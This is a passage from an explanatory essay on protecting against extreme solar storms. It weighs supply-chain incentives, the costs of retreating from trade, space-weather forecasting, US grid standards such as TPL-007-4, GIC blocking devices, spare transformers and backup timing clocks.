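Market power can make the shortage worse. In *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?*, Capponi, Du and Stiglitz (2024) model suppliers that must choose their capacity before they know demand. Suppliers tend to build less than society needs because part of the benefit of extra capacity goes to customers through lower prices, and because suppliers can charge more during a shortage. This happens even in a version of the model without rare large shocks. Capponi and colleagues add that building for every possible emergency would be wasteful.

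Proposed remedies include subsidies for capacity, more competition and more advance orders. Advance orders are especially relevant to transformers, because a manufacturer is more likely to build a new production line if utilities have already committed to buy.

Specialised parts create a related problem. Ferrari and Pesaresi (2025), in *Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains*, model suppliers that can tailor a part to some customers or make a plainer one that fits many. The tailored part is more valuable in normal times but harder to replace. If a missing battery stops a car factory, the makers of tyres and cameras also lose sales. The battery maker has no reason to consider those losses, so suppliers specialise too much.

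The weakest link in such a chain is the part most likely to fail when it can't be replaced in time. A part that fails 5% of the time, with a 10% chance that no replacement is available, stops production 0.5% of the time. A part that fails 1% of the time, but with a 90% chance that no replacement is available, stops it 0.9% of the time. Large transformers resemble the second part, since they rarely fail and each usually suits only a few sites.

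Ferrari and Pesaresi find that common technical standards generally help. If 20 substations all have different transformers, the owner needs 20 spares to be ready for a single failure at any of them, but only one if the transformers share a design. The standard design might be less efficient at some sites, so utilities would pay something every year for the flexibility.

*Risk Propagation in Endogenous Supply Chains* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the choice of suppliers. Firms in its model spread their orders too little because they ignore the benefit to their customers' customers. If they took this benefit into account, the network would withstand most levels of risk.

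These results are theoretical and do not measure the shortage of spare capacity. They also apply within a single country. A closed economy with one domestic transformer factory would have the same bad incentives and fewer alternative suppliers, so countries need better rules about spare capacity whether or not the parts cross a border.

### Who gains and who pays

A net gain can hide large losses for some people. Redding (2026) explains that trade, much like a new technology, makes each country better off overall but usually leaves some people within it worse off. A country's average income is little comfort to a worker who lost a job to imports, and compensation from those who gained is possible but not automatic.

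The gains also differ between countries. *Benefit–Cost Analysis of Increased Trade* finds that the benefits of more trade are about 100 times the costs in low- and lower-middle-income countries, but only about five times in rich ones. Many of the poorer countries are at low magnetic latitudes, where the direct danger from a storm is usually smaller. A general retreat from trade would therefore do the most harm to people who face less of the risk, mainly to protect people in richer countries who could afford other protection.

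Losses from a storm would be concentrated too, and a dollar matters more to someone who has lost nearly everything. A common way to allow for this is to measure well-being by the logarithm of income. If everyone shares a 5.6% loss equally, the harm is close to what the simple average implies. If the same total loss falls on a tenth of the population, each losing 56% of their income, the harm is about 1.4 times as great. If it falls on 6% of the population, each losing 90%, the harm is about 2.5 times as great. These corrections are substantial but far too small to close a gap of 28 times or more.

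Some of the gains from globalisation also reduce the risk. Richer countries can afford satellites and spare equipment, and they share what they learn. According to Wismayer's *The Unseen Fury Of Solar Storms*, the British Met Office runs one of only three centres in the world that assess and forecast solar storms, and the others are in Boulder, Colorado, and Adelaide, Australia. Most countries could not easily build such a service alone.

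Trade does not deserve all of the credit, because scientists could share data even if their countries imported much less. Wismayer also points out that forecasting depends on satellites and computers that are themselves exposed to storms. Still, a poorer world would probably have fewer of both.

### Protection instead of retreat

Bringing production home on the scale the OECD simulated would cost more than $4 trillion a year in an $84 trillion economy. The expected storm loss, scaled to the same economy, is at most about $60 billion a year, or roughly $360 billion if the upper figure for deaths is included. Any sensible budget for protection against storms is therefore far below the cost of bringing production home, though it could still be many billions of dollars.

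Robert Muggah, founder of the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, argues in *How to upgrade globalization for our age of turmoil* (2026) that governments should manage interdependence through diversification and redundancy, since they cannot realistically undo it. Calvó López and Golub, in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains*, add that whole economies can find substitutes more easily than single firms can, and give Germany's response to the 2022 energy crisis as an example. This ability helps less with the few products that have no quick substitute, and specific protection matters most for those.

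### What forecasts and grid rules provided by late 2026

The American satellite SOLAR-1 began operational service on 10 June 2026, according to *SOLAR-1 Transition to Operations on June 10, 2026* (2026) from NOAA, the US government's weather and ocean agency. Launched in September 2025, it sits about a million miles from the Earth, towards the Sun. It is the first American satellite built only for continuous operational monitoring of space weather, so forecasters can rely less on ageing research spacecraft.

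Forecasters first see a CME in images from a coronagraph, an instrument that blocks the Sun's bright disc. They mark the edge of the cloud in two images taken minutes apart and calculate its speed from the distance it has moved. Wismayer watched a British forecaster track one at almost 800 miles per second. At that speed a cloud would take about 32 hours to reach the Earth.

SOLAR-1 cannot give much more notice of a storm's strength than earlier spacecraft that measured a CME's magnetic direction, because it is no farther from the Earth than they were. A CME travelling at the average speed of the 1859 one would get from SOLAR-1 to the Earth in about ten minutes. A longer firm warning would need a spacecraft much closer to the Sun.

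The British study by Oughton, Hapgood and colleagues estimated that existing forecasts could save £13 billion in a Carrington-sized storm. If the chance of such a storm is 1% each year, the saving averages £130 million a year for Britain alone. If the chance is 0.2%, it averages £26 million. A monitoring satellite typically costs hundreds of millions of dollars but serves many countries for years, so it is probably good value even if grid operators achieve only part of that saving.

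Grid rules determine whether anyone is ready to use the warning. The American standard, TPL-007-4, requires grid owners and operators to assess how defined geomagnetic storms would affect their equipment and draw up plans to correct any weaknesses, according to NERC's *TPL-007-4 Petition*. Its deadlines come from an order by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2016), which told NERC to allow one year for writing a plan, two years for changes that need no new hardware and four years for those that do. A utility could take about five years to fix a weakness after finding it.

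The standard remained in force, unchanged, in 2026. PolicyRisk's *Power Grid Braces for Solar Storms in Routine Data Extension* (2026) reports that FERC renewed its collection of information under the standard in May. PJM's *TPL-007 Update* (2026) schedules the first data request of its next assessment for the second quarter of 2026. The assessment will use models of the grid as expected in 2030.

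Critics think the standard assumes too weak a storm. The National Interest's *Placing Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025) calls the standard "dangerously low" and says that utilities wrongly take compliance as proof that their transformers are safe. But NERC argued that existing standards are sufficient when it asked FERC to reject a request for mandatory studies of solar storms and electromagnetic pulses, according to RTO Insider's *TPL-007*.

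NERC's main benchmark is an electric field of 8 volts per kilometre before adjustments for latitude and local rock, and a supplementary test uses 12. Oughton, Bor and colleagues estimated about 25 for the worst site in a 100-year storm. The figures are not directly comparable, because the main benchmark is an average over a wide area and theirs is a local peak. But a transformer is exposed to the field around its own lines, and FERC told NERC in 2016 to stop relying only on averages. The critics therefore have a reasonable case that the standard could miss some vulnerable substations, though they have not shown that the whole grid would collapse.

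### Blocking the current

A blocking device puts a capacitor between a transformer's neutral point and the ground. The capacitor lets alternating current through but stops a GIC. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the devices worked in operational tests but that few utilities had installed them. It also noted that capacitors in long lines, like those Hydro-Québec installed after 1989, can eliminate GICs. The Western Area Power Administration, a federal utility, switched on its first blocking device in South Dakota in November 2022, according to its *Protecting the Grid from Solar Storms*.

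The Secure the Grid Coalition's *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025) calls for such protection nationwide and warns that an extreme storm could otherwise cause millions of deaths. The coalition is an advocacy group and recommends one company's product by name. Its warning goes well beyond what the engineering estimates support.

Installing devices to block geomagnetically induced currents (GICs) at every substation would probably be a mistake. Barnes, Mate and Bent (2024), in *A Review of the GIC Blocker Placement Problem*, consider this too expensive. The devices work well only on some types of transformer, and can interfere with the relays that detect faults. Blocking the current at one transformer can also push more of it through others, so a utility that protects its own equipment could harm its neighbour's.

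Choosing the best sites therefore means modelling the whole grid. The methods that Barnes and colleagues reviewed could handle networks of fewer than 2,000 connection points, but the grid of the eastern United States has about 60,000. Utilities can still make a good start with simpler rules. *Case Study Effects of Geomagnetically Induced Current GIC Neutral Blocking Device* (2015), a study of American Electric Power's grid, found that many transformers would carry little GIC even in a severe storm, and tested the devices only where the current exceeded 15 amperes per phase.

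Whether the devices pay for themselves depends mostly on how long a blackout would last. Oughton, Bor and colleagues estimate the American loss in a 100-year storm at $1.22 billion a day. If 1,000 devices prevented all of it, each would save an average of about $24,000 a year if the blackout would otherwise last two days, or $366,000 if it would last 30. A device costing several hundred thousand dollars would be a doubtful purchase if it prevented a two-day blackout, but clearly worth buying if it prevented a 30-day one. Utilities can reduce that uncertainty by protecting the transformers that would take longest to replace.

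### Spares, clocks and practice

Spare transformers are useful whether a flood, an attack or a solar storm destroys the original. Some large transformers take three to six years to make, according to *The National Interest*. The Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* describes American programmes for sharing spare equipment, which grew after gunmen attacked a substation at Metcalf, California, in 2013. Sharing lowers the cost for each member because accidents and attacks usually strike one utility at a time. A solar storm could damage equipment at many neighbouring utilities at once, so the pool should include members in distant regions.

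Backups for satellite timing are much cheaper. A clock's error grows as

time error = frequency error × time since the last correction

Some telephone networks and grid instruments need time accurate to about a millionth of a second. A good quartz clock that is off by one part in ten billion costs hundreds of dollars and stays within that limit for almost three hours. An atomic clock that is off by one part in a trillion costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars and stays within it for more than 11 days. Either could bridge gaps in the time signal of tens of minutes, the longest that Hapgood and colleagues expect, though the quartz clock would need a good signal between gaps to reset itself.

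Accurate positioning is harder to back up than accurate timing. Even a receiver that uses several countries' satellites can fail, because a disturbed ionosphere can distort all their signals at once.

Rehearsing manual methods for one full day a year takes only about 0.4% of a staff member's working time. A hospital that did this would also be better prepared for a cyberattack or an ordinary power cut, which are far more common than great solar storms.

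The physicist Richard Garwin (2015) recommended more drastic preparation for the grid in testimony to the US Senate. He wanted operators to have the training and equipment to switch off threatened lines within seconds, and to split the grid quickly into islands that could keep running on their own power stations. Many customers would keep their electricity, and the islands would make it easier to restart the rest of the grid. Garwin also wanted blocking devices installed, starting with the most important lines.

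Barnes and colleagues note that switching off lines reduces the grid's capacity and may force operators to cut off some customers, and a false alarm could cause the blackout operators were trying to prevent. But customers in an isolated section of the grid lose the benefits of the wider grid for only a few hours or days in a century, whereas a country that permanently withdrew from trade would lose the benefits of trade every year.
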